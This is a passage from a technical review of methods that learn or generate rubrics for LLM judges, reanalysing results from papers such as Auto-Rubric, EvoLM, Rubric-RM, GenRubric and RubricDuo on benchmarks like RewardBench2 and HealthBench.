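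Numeric scales introduce a similar weakness. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reverses the numbering of a rubric's levels while keeping their descriptions, so that the best description gets the lowest number. After converting the scores back, it finds that the reversal affected every tested judge to some extent. A judge's score therefore depends partly on what high numbers usually mean, even when the rubric defines them differently.

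### Moving a list to another judge

If the judge supplies much of the knowledge, the same list should help a strong judge more than a weak one. Xie and colleagues compared two models of about the same size, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the list learned from HelpSteer3. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, no list | Qwen3-8B, with list | Llama-3.1-8B, no list | Llama-3.1-8B, with list |
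|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.93 | 93.50 | 76.21 | 79.80 |
| RewardBench2 | 74.37 | 80.91 | 43.80 | 45.36 |
| RM-Bench | 86.90 | 88.28 | 55.99 | 58.57 |
| JudgeBench | 73.14 | 75.71 | 61.71 | 63.57 |

The list helped both judges on every benchmark, but Llama remained far behind Qwen. On RewardBench2, it removed about a quarter of Qwen's errors and only 3% of Llama's. It also removed a larger share of Qwen's errors than of Llama's on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. RewardBench is the exception, perhaps because Qwen had little room to improve there. Most of these results fit Xie and colleagues' description of their method as a "performance multiplier" that can't replace the judge's own ability.

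They also gave judges lists written by other models. Lists written by Qwen3-32B worked best across judges on RewardBench2, where one of them raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7.0 points. Claude 4 Sonnet was the most accurate judge, but its lists helped the other judges less, possibly because a strong model leaves out criteria it doesn't need itself.

In the full results from Xie and colleagues, the HelpSteer3 list lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy on RM-Bench from 87.70% to 83.15%, which contradicts their statement that every list improved every judge in this comparison. The smaller Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-32B both improved with the same list, and Qwen3-14B itself improved slightly with the UltraFeedback list. A developer would have had no reason to expect this from the list's wording, so a list needs testing with the judge that will use it.

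Replacing a judge with a newer version carries the same risk. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) finds that a new judge can rank responses differently as well as score them more or less harshly. Harshness matters little for preference pairs, because a judge that is equally harsh on both responses still picks the same winner. A change in ranking reverses the verdict, and raising or lowering all the scores together cannot undo it. The paper recommends testing the new judge on a fixed set of examples before using it for anything important.

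*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write criteria that help a much smaller judge, Qwen3-1.7B. The model writes new criteria for each prompt instead of learning one fixed list, but the experiment separates the judge from the rubric unusually well. During training, criteria earned a higher reward if they led the small judge to score a preferred response further above a rejected one. Li and colleagues then froze the trained model and gave its criteria to three judges that were not used in its training. The figures are percentages, and they compare these criteria with ones Qwen3-8B wrote before training.

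| Judge | RewardBench2, before | RewardBench2, after | JudgeBench, before | JudgeBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (used in training) | 26.2 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.7 | 62.4 | 46.6 | 62.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 40.5 | 43.9 | 38.0 | 39.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.1 | 28.7 | 24.6 | 35.7 |

For the two Qwen judges, both the criteria and the judge matter. On RewardBench2, switching from the old criteria to the new ones adds 19.8 points for the small judge and 22.7 for the large one. Switching from the small judge to the large one adds 13.5 points with the old criteria and 16.4 with the new. Other model families benefit less consistently from the new criteria. OLMo gains only a few points, and Mistral loses slightly on one benchmark but gains 11.1 points on the other. Before training, OLMo was about as accurate as Qwen3-8B on RewardBench2, so a lack of general ability doesn't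 easily explain its small gain there. The training may have produced wording that especially suits Qwen models.

Training with several judges at once might prevent this. Li and colleagues tried five small judges from four model families and rewarded criteria in three ways. One version, which rewarded agreement among the judges as well as correct verdicts, raised OLMo's average score across the JudgeBench categories from 40.2% to 46.2%. The other two versions did worse with OLMo than the writer trained with a single judge, although Li and colleagues claim all three were consistently better. Using more judges therefore isn't enough by itself, and the choice of reward seems to matter too.

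The trained criteria helped the small judge partly because they contained more of the knowledge it lacked. After training, the share of criteria that were bare labels, such as a heading with no explanation, fell from 21.9% to 0.3%, and the share that stated a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. For a problem about the largest area that a perimeter of 48 can enclose, one criterion gave the answer, 144, and carried 80% of the weight. A judge that couldn't solve the problem could still look for that number. Auto-Rubric's headings can apply to many more prompts because they leave the judge to supply such knowledge itself.

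## Measured results on new prompts, domains and people

Five general headings can apply to almost any prompt if the judge knows enough to interpret them. The main experiment by Xie and colleagues is one test of this. They learned a single list from 70 HelpSteer3 pairs, all from the general-conversation part of the dataset, and gave it to six judges on four benchmarks without adapting it to any benchmark. The benchmarks include mathematics, code and safety.

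### One list on four benchmarks

These are the percentages of correct verdicts for three of the judges, first without the list and then with it:

| Judge | RewardBench | RewardBench2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 92.93 → 93.50 | 74.37 → 80.91 | 86.90 → 88.28 | 73.14 → 75.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.96 → 93.80 | 75.55 → 82.27 | 85.67 → 88.11 | 75.71 → 80.86 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 94.61 → 95.81 | 86.70 → 86.90 | 85.70 → 89.49 | 78.29 → 83.18 |

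The list raised all twelve scores. The Qwen models gained most on RewardBench2. Claude gained almost nothing on that benchmark but 3.8 points on RM-Bench and 4.9 on JudgeBench, so a strong judge can benefit too.

Xie and colleagues used the judge's majority verdict from ten votes on RewardBench2 and from five votes each on RewardBench and JudgeBench. On RM-Bench the judge voted once. The judge had the same number of votes with and without the list, so voting doesn't explain the gains. On RewardBench2, the list's advantage stayed at six to seven points whether the judge voted once or 30 times.

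The gains were also consistent when Xie and colleagues ran the whole procedure five times, with different HelpSteer3 pairs each time. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the average gains were 0.8 points on RewardBench, 6.5 on RewardBench2, 2.3 on RM-Bench and 5.0 on JudgeBench. The standard deviation across the five rubric lists was at most 0.35 points, and even the worst list scored higher than the best run without a list.

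This stability could mean that people share a small set of criteria, or that Qwen3-32B would write much the same list whatever it read. The five runs can't distinguish these explanations because the model saw preference pairs in all of them.

### What other prompts achieve

The table compares the learned list with other prompts, using each judge's average over the four benchmarks. "Examples" means the judge's prompt contained five preference pairs instead of a list. "Arena-Hard" is a judging prompt written by hand for another benchmark.

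| Judge | No list | Examples | Arena-Hard | ICAI | Auto-Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.84 | 79.32 | 82.25 | 84.45 | 84.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.95 | 80.66 | 82.91 | 85.55 | 84.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.47 | 81.49 | 82.92 | 83.54 | 86.26 |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.04 | 85.39 | 88.48 | 89.15 | 89.30 |
| GPT-4o | 75.33 | 76.23 | 77.90 | 76.21 | 79.30 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.33 | 85.15 | 87.77 | 87.75 | 88.85 |

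Auto-Rubric has the highest average for five of the six judges. Over all six, it gains 2.8 points on average, compared with 1.8 for ICAI and 1.0 for the Arena-Hard prompt. The five examples made most judges worse, so preference pairs seem to help more once a model has turned them into criteria. (The comparison isn't quite fair, because the list drew on 70 pairs.)

Auto-Rubric's lead over ICAI is very small for two of the judges, and ICAI scores higher with Qwen3-14B. The 2.7-point lead with Qwen3-32B comes almost entirely from JudgeBench, where ICAI scored 70.85% and Auto-Rubric 80.86%. On the other three benchmarks, the average difference is 0.3 points. ICAI's JudgeBench score looks odd, because Qwen3-32B did better with no list (75.71%) and the much smaller Qwen3-8B reached 76.71% with ICAI. Xie and colleagues don't say which pairs ICAI learned from or how many, so it's hard to know what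 the comparison measures.

The handwritten Arena-Hard prompt raises a bigger problem. It was not learned from these pairs, yet it beat the learned list in six of the 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, including Qwen3-32B on RewardBench2 (83.22% versus 82.27%). Some of the largest gains in the main experiment are therefore possible without HelpSteer3. But the handwritten prompt was much less reliable. It cut Qwen3-14B's accuracy on RewardBench from 92.66% to 81.41%, while the learned list raised it slightly. A second handwritten prompt, from MT-Bench, lowered the average for four of the six judges.

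The experiment gives good evidence that a written list of general criteria helps these judges, and that this list works better than two handwritten prompts. It gives much weaker evidence that the 70 pairs caused the gain, because it doesn't test a list in the same format that Qwen3-32B writes without seeing any pairs. If that list also gained six points on RewardBench2, the preference data would have contributed almost nothing.

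### Gains by domain

Xie and colleagues break down the results for Qwen3-32B, which also wrote the list. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the share of the judge's errors on RM-Bench that the list removed.

| Domain | No list (%) | With list (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 70.37 | 77.00 | +6.63 | 22% |
| Mathematics | 89.29 | 91.89 | +2.60 | 24% |
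| Code | 74.90 | 76.95 | +2.05 | 8% |
| Safety, should refuse | 94.68 | 96.64 | +1.96 | 37% |
| Safety, should answer | 85.42 | 85.35 | −0.07 | none |

The judge's accuracy rose by the most points on chat. Xie and colleagues say they expected this because the training pairs were conversations, but the judge also had more room to improve on chat. The list removed about the same share of errors in mathematics, a field it never mentions. Weak transfer is clearer in code, where the judge was wrong on a quarter of the pairs and the list fixed few of them. The list made no difference overall on requests that a model should answer despite a possible safety concern.

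The gains were larger on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. Adding the list raised accuracy on these pairs from 77.74% to 82.42% overall and from 36.95% to 50.90% in chat. The chat gain is the largest in the breakdown. Without the list, the judge usually chose the better-looking but worse answer in chat, and even with the list it was right only about half the time.

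The results on RewardBench2 are more uneven:

| Category | No list (%) | With list (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | 56.86 | 82.35 | +25.49 |
| Safety | 77.13 | 87.47 | +10.34 |
| Factuality | 65.68 | 74.53 | +8.84 |
| Precise instruction following | 46.88 | 52.50 | +5.62 |
| Mathematics | 85.79 | 86.34 | +0.55 |
| Focus | 92.93 | 93.13 | +0.20 |

The gain in factuality fits the list, which has a heading for accuracy. The list also has a heading for strict compliance with the user's requirements, but this reminder evidently wasn't enough, since the judge still got nearly half of the questions on precise instructions wrong. Safety improved by ten points, although none of the headings is about safety.

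The 25-point gain in the ties category is harder to interpret. Questions in this category have several equally correct answers, and a good judge should rank all of them above the wrong ones. Xie and colleagues attribute the gain to explicit criteria that resolve ambiguous cases. But their judging prompt forbids ties, and they don't explain how they scored questions where some responses deserve the same rank. Until they do, it's safer not to treat the gain as evidence about ambiguous preferences in general.

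### The comparison with trained reward models

In the paper's main result, Qwen3-8B with the list scored 80.91% on RewardBench2, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million preference pairs, scored 78.20%. Xie and colleagues describe this as a roughly 370,000-fold reduction in the data required.

The overall scores may not be comparable with those of the reward models. Qwen3-32B with the list has a reported overall score of 82.27%, but the plain average of its six category scores is 79.4%, so the overall score must give larger categories more weight. The reward models' scores appear to come from their original publications, and the paper doesn't say how those weight the categories. If they weight them equally, and doing the same for Qwen3-8B lowered its score by the same 2.9 points, it would score 78.0%, just behind the reward model. RM-Bench has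 the same problem, since its overall scores are also higher than a plain average of the domains.

The comparison also attributes to the 70 pairs some performance that Qwen3-8B already had without them. With no list, and so no preference pairs, Qwen3-8B averaged 81.84% over the four benchmarks, almost the same as the reward model's 81.98%. The strongest reward model in the comparison, Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, averaged 90.93%, higher than any judge with a learned list.

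### Human labels and AI labels

Xie and colleagues repeated the experiment with their UltraFeedback list, and the averages were close. Qwen3-8B scored 84.60% with the human-labelled source and 84.42% with the AI-labelled one. Qwen3-32B scored 86.26% and 85.09%, and Claude scored 88.85% and 88.04%. They conclude that the method extracts criteria that generalise, whether humans or an AI labelled the data.

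The two lists aren't interchangeable for a particular judge, though, because the averages hide some large differences. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on RM-Bench fell with the HelpSteer3 list but was 5.6 points higher with the UltraFeedback list. GPT-4o scored 69.71% on JudgeBench with the HelpSteer3 list, 68.29% with no list and 65.71% with the UltraFeedback list.

Similar averages also don't show how much of either list came from the data and how much from Qwen3-32B. A better test would apply each list to the other dataset's pairs. If the HelpSteer3 list predicted HelpSteer3 choices better than the UltraFeedback list did, it would contain something specific to those annotators. The benchmarks can't show this, because neither group of annotators labeled them.

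### New choices by people

Accuracy is much lower when the test is to predict people's choices. Clifford and colleagues learned lists from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM and tested them on other pairs from the same dataset. A judge reading the list was right on 64.5% of test pairs with ICAI and 65.5% with ICAI+. Averaging their results over the six models gives these figures for each dataset:

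| Dataset | Test pairs | ICAI (%) | ICAI+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 128 | 64.9 | 68.0 |
| Chatbot Arena | 400 | 60.5 | 60.6 |
| PRISM | 400 | 68.2 | 67.8 |

The whole one-point improvement comes from AlpacaEval, the smallest test set. On the two larger sets, rewriting the principles made practically no difference to a judge that reads the list.

The judge was right on only 66.4% of the training pairs with ICAI and 67.2% with ICAI+, in each case about two points higher than on new prompts of the same kind. Because accuracy was low even on the training pairs, overfitting isn't the main problem. This suggests that the lists leave out many of the reasons for people's choices, or that the choices are hard to predict from any list.

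People's choices are hard to predict partly because people disagree. On a benchmark, one answer is usually better for a reason that anyone could check, such as a correct calculation. Two people who read the condolence messages from the earlier example might choose differently without either making a mistake. Suppose a share $q_i$ of people would choose the first response in pair $i$, and each label comes from one person picked at random. Even a judge that knew every $q_i$ could expect an accuracy of only

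$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(q_i,\,1-q_i).$$

If people split 90 to 10 on half the pairs and 60 to 40 on the other half, the limit on accuracy is 75%. A score of 65% would then be only 10 points below the best possible result. The experiment doesn't establish the limit for these three datasets, because estimating it requires several people to label the same pairs. The limit probably differs between datasets, since PRISM's conversations often concern contested values, while Chatbot Arena's visitors ask whatever they like.

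Clifford and colleagues don't report how the judges did without a list, so we can't tell from their figures whether the lists helped. Findeis and colleagues compared judges with and without a list on AlpacaEval. They also adapted PopAlign, in which the judge writes its own principles for each pair without seeing any labels.

| What the judge used | GPT-3.5-Turbo (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 64.87 | 72.56 |
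| Learned list | 67.44 | 68.46 |
| Its own principles for each pair | 67.18 | 69.05 |

The learned list helped the weaker model a little and lowered the stronger one's score by about four points. With both models, principles the judge wrote without any preference data did about as well as the learned ones. This is close to the comparison missing from the Auto-Rubric experiment, and it suggests that learning adds very little on ordinary preferences. The reversed-label results show that a learned list can carry information from the labels, but here the judge already had most of that information.

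Part of GPT-4o's loss may come from the instruction to follow the rules if they apply and otherwise choose at random. A judge that follows this instruction can't use its own judgment on pairs the rules don't cover, and GPT-4o's judgment was more accurate than GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Auto-Rubric's judging prompt has no such instruction, so its judges could still use their own judgment on those pairs. This may help explain why a general list of rules raised GPT-4o's scores on Auto-Rubric's benchmarks but lowered them here.

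### Lists for particular people

Findeis and colleagues wrote lists for two Chatbot Arena users with different tastes, which provides a small test of transfer between people. Each entry below is an average over six runs.

| List given to GPT-4o | User A's 12 pairs (%) | User B's 9 pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 83.33 | 88.89 |
| User A's list | 93.06 | 79.63 |
| User B's list | 83.33 | 94.44 |

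Each list did best on the choices of the person it came from, but with so few pairs the differences are very small. User A's list led to about one more correct choice on A's twelve pairs and about one fewer on B's nine. User B's list did not change A's average. Findeis and colleagues also tested each list on the same pairs that produced it, so the gains on a user's own pairs measure only fidelity. They accept this because they aimed to explain the existing choices. The results on the other user's pairs are a fairer test of transfer, since the list was not written from those pairs.

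They did the same with two groups of PRISM participants, born in different parts of the world:

| List given to GPT-4o | Group A's 30 pairs (%) | Group B's 80 pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 58.33 | 57.08 |
| Group A's list | 77.22 | 37.92 |
| Group B's list | 50.00 | 61.46 |

The contrast is much stronger here. Group A's list did worse than chance on group B's pairs, often favouring the response that B had rejected. A's lists asked for concise answers, while B's often asked for more detailed descriptions.

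Findeis and colleagues kept only the pairs in which group A preferred the model Mistral-7b to another model, and those in which group B rejected Llama-2-7b. Any rule that recognises Mistral-7b's style would therefore match every label in group A's data, so the list may describe how one model writes rather than what the group generally wants. These pairs also had no separate test set, so we don't know whether the list would predict the group's other choices. The results therefore don't show that people from one region like short answers and people from the other like long ones.

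A third experiment did separate learning from testing. Findeis and colleagues used Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, learning one list from 100 pairs of each kind and testing it on 1,000 others. With each list, the judge did better on new pairs of the same kind than it did without a list, but neither list worked well on the other kind. The harmlessness annotators saw prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and chose the less harmful response, so a list that rewards refusing such requests would be wrong for people who were asked to choose the more helpful answer. Of the three experiments, this one gives the best evidence that a short list can capture what distinguishes one set of judgments from another and still work on new prompts.

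### Training models with learned lists

A developer can also use a learned list to produce training data. Xie and colleagues used a judge with the HelpSteer3 list to label pairs of responses to prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model.

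The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won against a fixed opponent. The controlled scores are meant to remove the effect of style in Arena-Hard and of length in AlpacaEval.

| Source of the training labels | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.3 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| AI judge | 51.0 | 44.4 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
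| Skywork reward model | 55.1 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| Judge with learned list | 54.2 | 57.0 | 42.8 | 42.2 |

The learned list produced higher controlled scores than the Skywork labels, but slightly lower raw scores. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the list trained the model to write better answers, not just longer ones. This is plausible because one heading in the list covers concise wording and avoiding excessive formatting.

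The style-controlled result on Arena-Hard is surprising, however, because only Xie and colleagues' model gained when the benchmark controlled for style. Every other version of the model in their comparison lost between 3.4 and 8.5 points. They took all the other scores from a 2025 paper by Viswanathan and colleagues without rerunning them, so a difference in how the two teams ran the benchmark could account for some of the gap. Testing the original model again alongside the new one would be an easy way to settle this.

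The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the list from the effect of the judge. The "AI judge" in the table comes from the other paper, and Xie and colleagues don't name the model that applied their list. To measure what the list contributed, they would also need to train on labels from the same judge working without the list.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (May 2026) applies learned rubrics to image generation and editing. Three models that can read images were tested as judges, and with the rubric they agreed with human preferences more often on all four tests, by 1.7 to 6.3 points. The small model Qwen3-VL-8B gained the most, rising from 59.2% to 65.5% on judging edited images. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the three, gained 1.7 to 3.8 points.

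The learned list then served as the reward in training. For each prompt, the image model produced two images, and a judge used the list to pick a winner. Training made the steps that led to the winner more probable and those that led to the loser less probable. The judge and the list stayed fixed. The paper reports that the GenEval score rose from 0.66 to 0.80 and the DPG-Bench score from 83.84 to 85.76.

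GenEval is useful evidence because it automatically checks whether an image contains what the prompt specifies, such as the right number of objects. The image model couldn't raise this score just by exploiting the judge's preferences. But GenEval mostly measures prompt following, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer the new images.

Scoring the same model with a second judge can show how much of a gain depends on the first. *Autorubric* (March 2026), a separate work with a nearly identical name, reports a reinforcement-learning run that improved the model's score by 0.039 under one judge but by only 0.023, about 40% less, under another.

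## Criteria composed for each prompt

A learned list gives the judge the same few criteria for a condolence message and a tax question, and the judge has to work out what each criterion requires for each prompt. The main alternative is to have a model write new criteria for every prompt. These could require a short, warm message for the condolence prompt, and the conditions for the deduction and a worked example for the tax question. The judge uses each criterion for only one prompt, so the procedure that writes the criteria has to transfer to new prompts, but the individual criteria don't.

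Researchers have tried four designs, which differ mainly in what the writer of the criteria works from:

| Design | What the writer works from | What it produces | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained generator | The prompt, after training on other prompts | A new rubric | It repeats the habits of its training |
| Retrieval | The prompt and rubrics for related prompts | A rubric adapted from old ones | It copies details that don't apply |
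| Shared standard plus additions | A standard for the type of work, and the task | A mostly inherited rubric | The standard may record custom, not quality |
| The task alone | The prompt, with no responses | What the prompt states or implies | It misses what the prompt leaves out |

### Trained generators

OpenRubrics is a collection of preference pairs with rubrics, filtered for agreement with the preference labels. Liu and colleagues used it to train two models, together called Rubric-RM. One model learns to write a rubric from the prompt alone, although the model that wrote the training rubrics had also seen both responses. The other reads the rubric and two responses and picks the better response.

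Over ten sets of response pairs, the version with 8 billion parameters was right 70.1% of the time. That is 8.4 points higher than the 61.7% average of RM-R1-7B, the best comparison model of similar size. The gain varies widely, averaging 13.0 points on the five sets that test whether a response follows precise instructions and 3.7 on the other five. On HelpSteer3, where people made the choices, it is only 1.8 points.

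A prompt with precise instructions already contains some of its own criteria. For example, one prompt asked for a vivid character in fewer than two paragraphs. Rubric-RM's generator copied the limit into the rubric as a hard rule, and its judge chose correctly. Two other judges preferred the more detailed response, which broke the limit.

RM-R1-7B differs from Rubric-RM in its training data and base model, so the 8.4-point difference doesn't isolate what the rubrics add. Untrained Qwen3-8B, writing and applying its own rubrics, averaged 57.7%, but training changed both the rubric writer and the judge, so we can't tell which improved. In the paper's cleanest comparison, which involves no training, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite averaged 64.9% as a judge without criteria and 71.3% with criteria that GPT-4.1-Mini wrote for each prompt. Per-prompt criteria added 6.4 points without any preference data.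 They raised accuracy on precise instructions from 13.2% to 42.5%, but lowered it on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs from 89.6% to 79.6%.

*GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Rubric-RM on harder material. Eight models answered 700 prompts with expert-written rubrics from medicine, finance, law and long research reports. A judge graded the answers under the generated rubric and again under the expert one. The study compared the two resulting rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

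| Writer of the rubric | Rank correlation | Pairs ordered as the expert rubric orders them (%) | Rubric length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no rubric training | 0.21 | 40.0 | 232 |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 0.26 | 35.3 | 188 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 58.0 | 647 |
| GenRubric-8B | 0.45 | 60.9 | 1,253 |

The measure counts a tie as an error whenever the expert rubric ranks one answer higher, so Rubric-RM's 35.3% is not necessarily worse than a coin flip. The judge here gives a yes or no on each criterion, so a short rubric often produces ties. Rubric-RM also writes its rubrics for a judge that compares two responses side by side. The rank correlation penalizes ties less, but it still shows only a small improvement over the untrained model. On these prompts, training on preference pairs seems to have taught the generator little about what experts check.

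GenRubric learns differently. Its training starts with about 207,000 examples of prompts with rubrics, most of them from an existing collection. It continues with reinforcement learning on prompts that have no labels, responses or rubrics attached. The generator writes eight rubrics for one prompt. A second model writes a response to satisfy each rubric, then grades every response under all of them. If $s_{ij}$ is the number of points that response $i$ earns under rubric $j$, $P_j$ is the most it could earn, and $m$ is the number of valid rubrics, the main reward for rubric $i$ is

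$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{s_{ij}}{P_j}.$$

If one rubric for the tax question required only a polite tone, it would lead to a polite, empty answer that would do badly under the rubrics that include the conditions of the deduction. The reward therefore favours rubrics that cover what the others cover, but it can't reveal a requirement that all eight miss. It also encourages long rubrics, which have a further advantage in this test because their totals are less likely to tie.

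The reinforcement learning did help, though. At the 8-billion-parameter size, the rank correlation was 0.17 for the base model, 0.32 after training on examples and 0.45 after reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues also tested professional fields that neither stage of training had included, with only three answers to rank per prompt. There the correlation rose from 0.12 for the base model to 0.21, and the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from 38.7% to 51.7%. So some of the skill carries over to new fields, but a correlation of 0.21 is still weak.

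### Borrowing from earlier rubrics

A developer can show an ordinary model rubrics for similar prompts instead of training a generator. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tried this on HealthBench, whose rubrics come from physicians. For each new health question, the method finds the 20 most similar questions in the training set and puts them and their rubrics in the model's prompt.

Without examples, Qwen3-14B wrote generic rubrics. One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. The physicians' rubric included arranging transport with the staff and managing heavy bleeding. The model's rubric covered urgency and transfer but left out much of the detail.

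It also had a fault the paper doesn't discuss. A criterion with negative points is supposed to describe bad behaviour, but five of the ten criteria subtract points for good behaviour, such as 5 points for avoiding advice on home treatment. The judge adds up the points for every description that fits, so a response that did everything on the list would gain 17 points and lose 17. This may explain why rubrics written without examples gave the physicians' own responses an average score of −0.035, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics. With 20 random examples, the average rose to 0.397, so examples may help partly by showing the format.

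Similar examples helped more than random ones. The correlation between scores under the generated rubrics and scores under the physicians' rubrics was 0.43 with no examples, 0.47 with random ones and 0.55 with similar ones. But retrieval also made the rubrics more repetitive. Often one criterion rewarded a behaviour and another penalised its absence, so the same point counted twice.

Dhole and Agichtein also found that a rubric more similar to the physicians' can be worse for grading. They trained one generator with reinforcement learning, partly to imitate the physicians' criteria. Its rubrics were more similar to the physicians' than the untrained model's were on all five measures, but its scores correlated less well with the physicians' (0.33 compared with 0.43). A rubric can match most of an expert's criteria but assign the wrong points or miss the one criterion that separates the responses.

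Borrowing a whole rubric can also bring in details that don't fit. In *From Cases to Criteria*, Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026) describe a user who wants a hotel room for two nights for at most $300 in total, including taxes and fees. The most similar past request has a limit of $300 per night, and its rubric doesn't mention fees. The rubric for a restaurant booking has a more useful criterion, that the total includes the service charge. A search for similar prompts would probably miss it because the topics differ. Storing only an abstraction such as "stays within budget" would lose the check on fees.

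Their system, RubricDuo, keeps both abstract concepts and the original criteria. A model labels each criterion in past rubrics with what it checks, then groups the labels into shared concepts such as "budget compliance". Each concept stays linked to the criteria and prompts it came from. For a new prompt, the model picks the relevant concepts, looks at similar cases and drafts a rubric. It then revises each criterion separately, using past criteria with the same concept. In the hotel example, the restaurant's service charge could lead the model to add taxes and mandatory fees.

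Deng and colleagues used 917 prompts with human-written rubrics from a benchmark called RubricBench as the history and tested on another 230. They did the same with HealthBench. The figures show how often a judge preferred the better response:

| Rubric given to the judge | RubricBench (%) | HealthBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.96 | not reported |
| Written from the prompt alone | 47.08 | 40.00 |
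| RubricRAG | 50.65 | 47.63 |
| RubricDuo | 53.34 | 52.03 |
| Written by people | 75.11 | 56.08 |

The RubricBench column shows how much the choice of criteria matters. With human-written rubrics, the same judge was right on 75% of the pairs, so it could apply good criteria when it had them. With criteria that a model wrote from the prompt alone, it did no better than with no criteria. RubricDuo closed 22% of the gap between these model-written criteria and the human-written rubrics.

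This may not be due to the graph of concepts. When Deng and colleagues kept the two steps but replaced the graph with an ordinary search by meaning and keywords, accuracy was 53.00%, which is 0.34 points lower. The standard deviation over three runs was more than one point for both versions. The second step, revising the criteria one at a time, mattered more. It added 3.2 points to the roughly 50.2% that the drafts reached alone. The drafts scored slightly below RubricRAG, although the paper describes drafting as already better than every other method, which is true of similarity to the human rubrics.

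How much the history helps also depends on the model that writes the rubrics. Compared with writing from the prompt alone, RubricDuo added 9.5 points with Qwen3.5-flash, 6.3 with Qwen3.7-flash and 1.0 with Qwen3.8-flash, the newest of the three. With a model like Qwen3.8-flash, maintaining a library of past rubrics may no longer be worth the effort, at least for general prompts.

Deng and colleagues also tested RubricDuo on health questions with a history from RubricBench, which covers general tasks. It scored 47.90%, compared with 41.40% for rubrics from the prompt alone. This gain of 6.5 points is a little over half of the 12 points it gained with a history of health rubrics. The result is decent evidence that past criteria can help with unfamiliar prompts. But both retrieval methods start from hundreds of rubrics that people wrote, and learning from preference pairs is meant to avoid that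 labour. Neither paper tries a history of criteria learned from pairs.

### A shared standard with additions

Many prompts in one workplace are variations on the same job. *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses one standard for each role in finance and adds criteria for each task. About 60 to 70% of a task's criteria come from the standard, or roughly 26 to 30 of the 43 criteria in the median rubric.

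The standards come from real documents instead of preference pairs. For each role, the researchers collected at least 20 pieces of work by people who do that job, such as analysts' reports. A model lists the qualities of each document, and the method keeps those that appear in at least 60% of the documents. Auto-Rubric, by contrast, selects criteria for variety, regardless of how often they recur.

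Drawing rubrics from documents helps more when the work is specialised. In the paper's comparison, rubrics written from the prompt alone scored 89.2% for 30 conventional roles, and rubrics from the documents scored 90.7%. For 27 specialised roles, the prompt-only rubrics scored 78.0% and the document-based ones 99.1%. Apparently a language model can list what belongs in an ordinary analyst's report without the documents, but not what belongs in more obscure work. Wang and colleagues call these unwritten requirements tacit standards.

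However, a habit that most professionals share isn't necessarily a sign of quality. If every report has a long disclaimer, the method will probably turn the disclaimer into a criterion, because it extracts criteria from professional documents alone. A later check tries the rubric on weaker documents, but a criterion about disclaimers could pass if those documents lack one. Preference pairs contrast better and worse responses from the start. The released test set also can't be used to measure how well a standard transfers between tasks, because its 20 tasks cover 20 different roles and each standard has been applied to only one task.

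Wang and colleagues estimate that reuse cuts the time to build a task's rubric from about four hours to 35 minutes.

### Requirements that no pair can reveal

Professional documents can show what good answers have in common. Preference pairs can't, and this is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a response's score is a weighted sum of criteria, where $c_k(x,y)$ is 1 if response $y$ meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is its weight. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of the recorded choice depends only on the difference between the two scores:

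$$r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) = \sum_k w_k\big[c_k(x,y^+) - c_k(x,y^-)\big].$$

If both responses meet criterion $k$ in every pair, or both fail it in every pair, the bracket is always zero and $w_k$ drops out. Any weight then fits the data equally well, including zero, and more pairs from the same source don't help determine it.

In the tax question, both answers were about the tax law of the user's own country, so the choice between them doesn't show that the country matters. Yet covering the right country is probably the most important requirement. If a later model gives a clear, complete account of another country's rules, a rubric set that rewards "explains the conditions and works through an example" will favour it. A strong judge might notice the mistake, but only from its own knowledge, because the rubric set doesn't mention the country.

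A model that reads a pair can still propose such a criterion, because it can draw on information that isn't in the data. But the later steps make the criterion less likely to be kept. In ICAI, for example, a principle that favours neither response gets no net votes. OpenRubrics avoids part of the problem by copying the prompt's explicit requirements into the rubric whether or not they separate the responses, but this doesn't capture unstated requirements, such as the right country.

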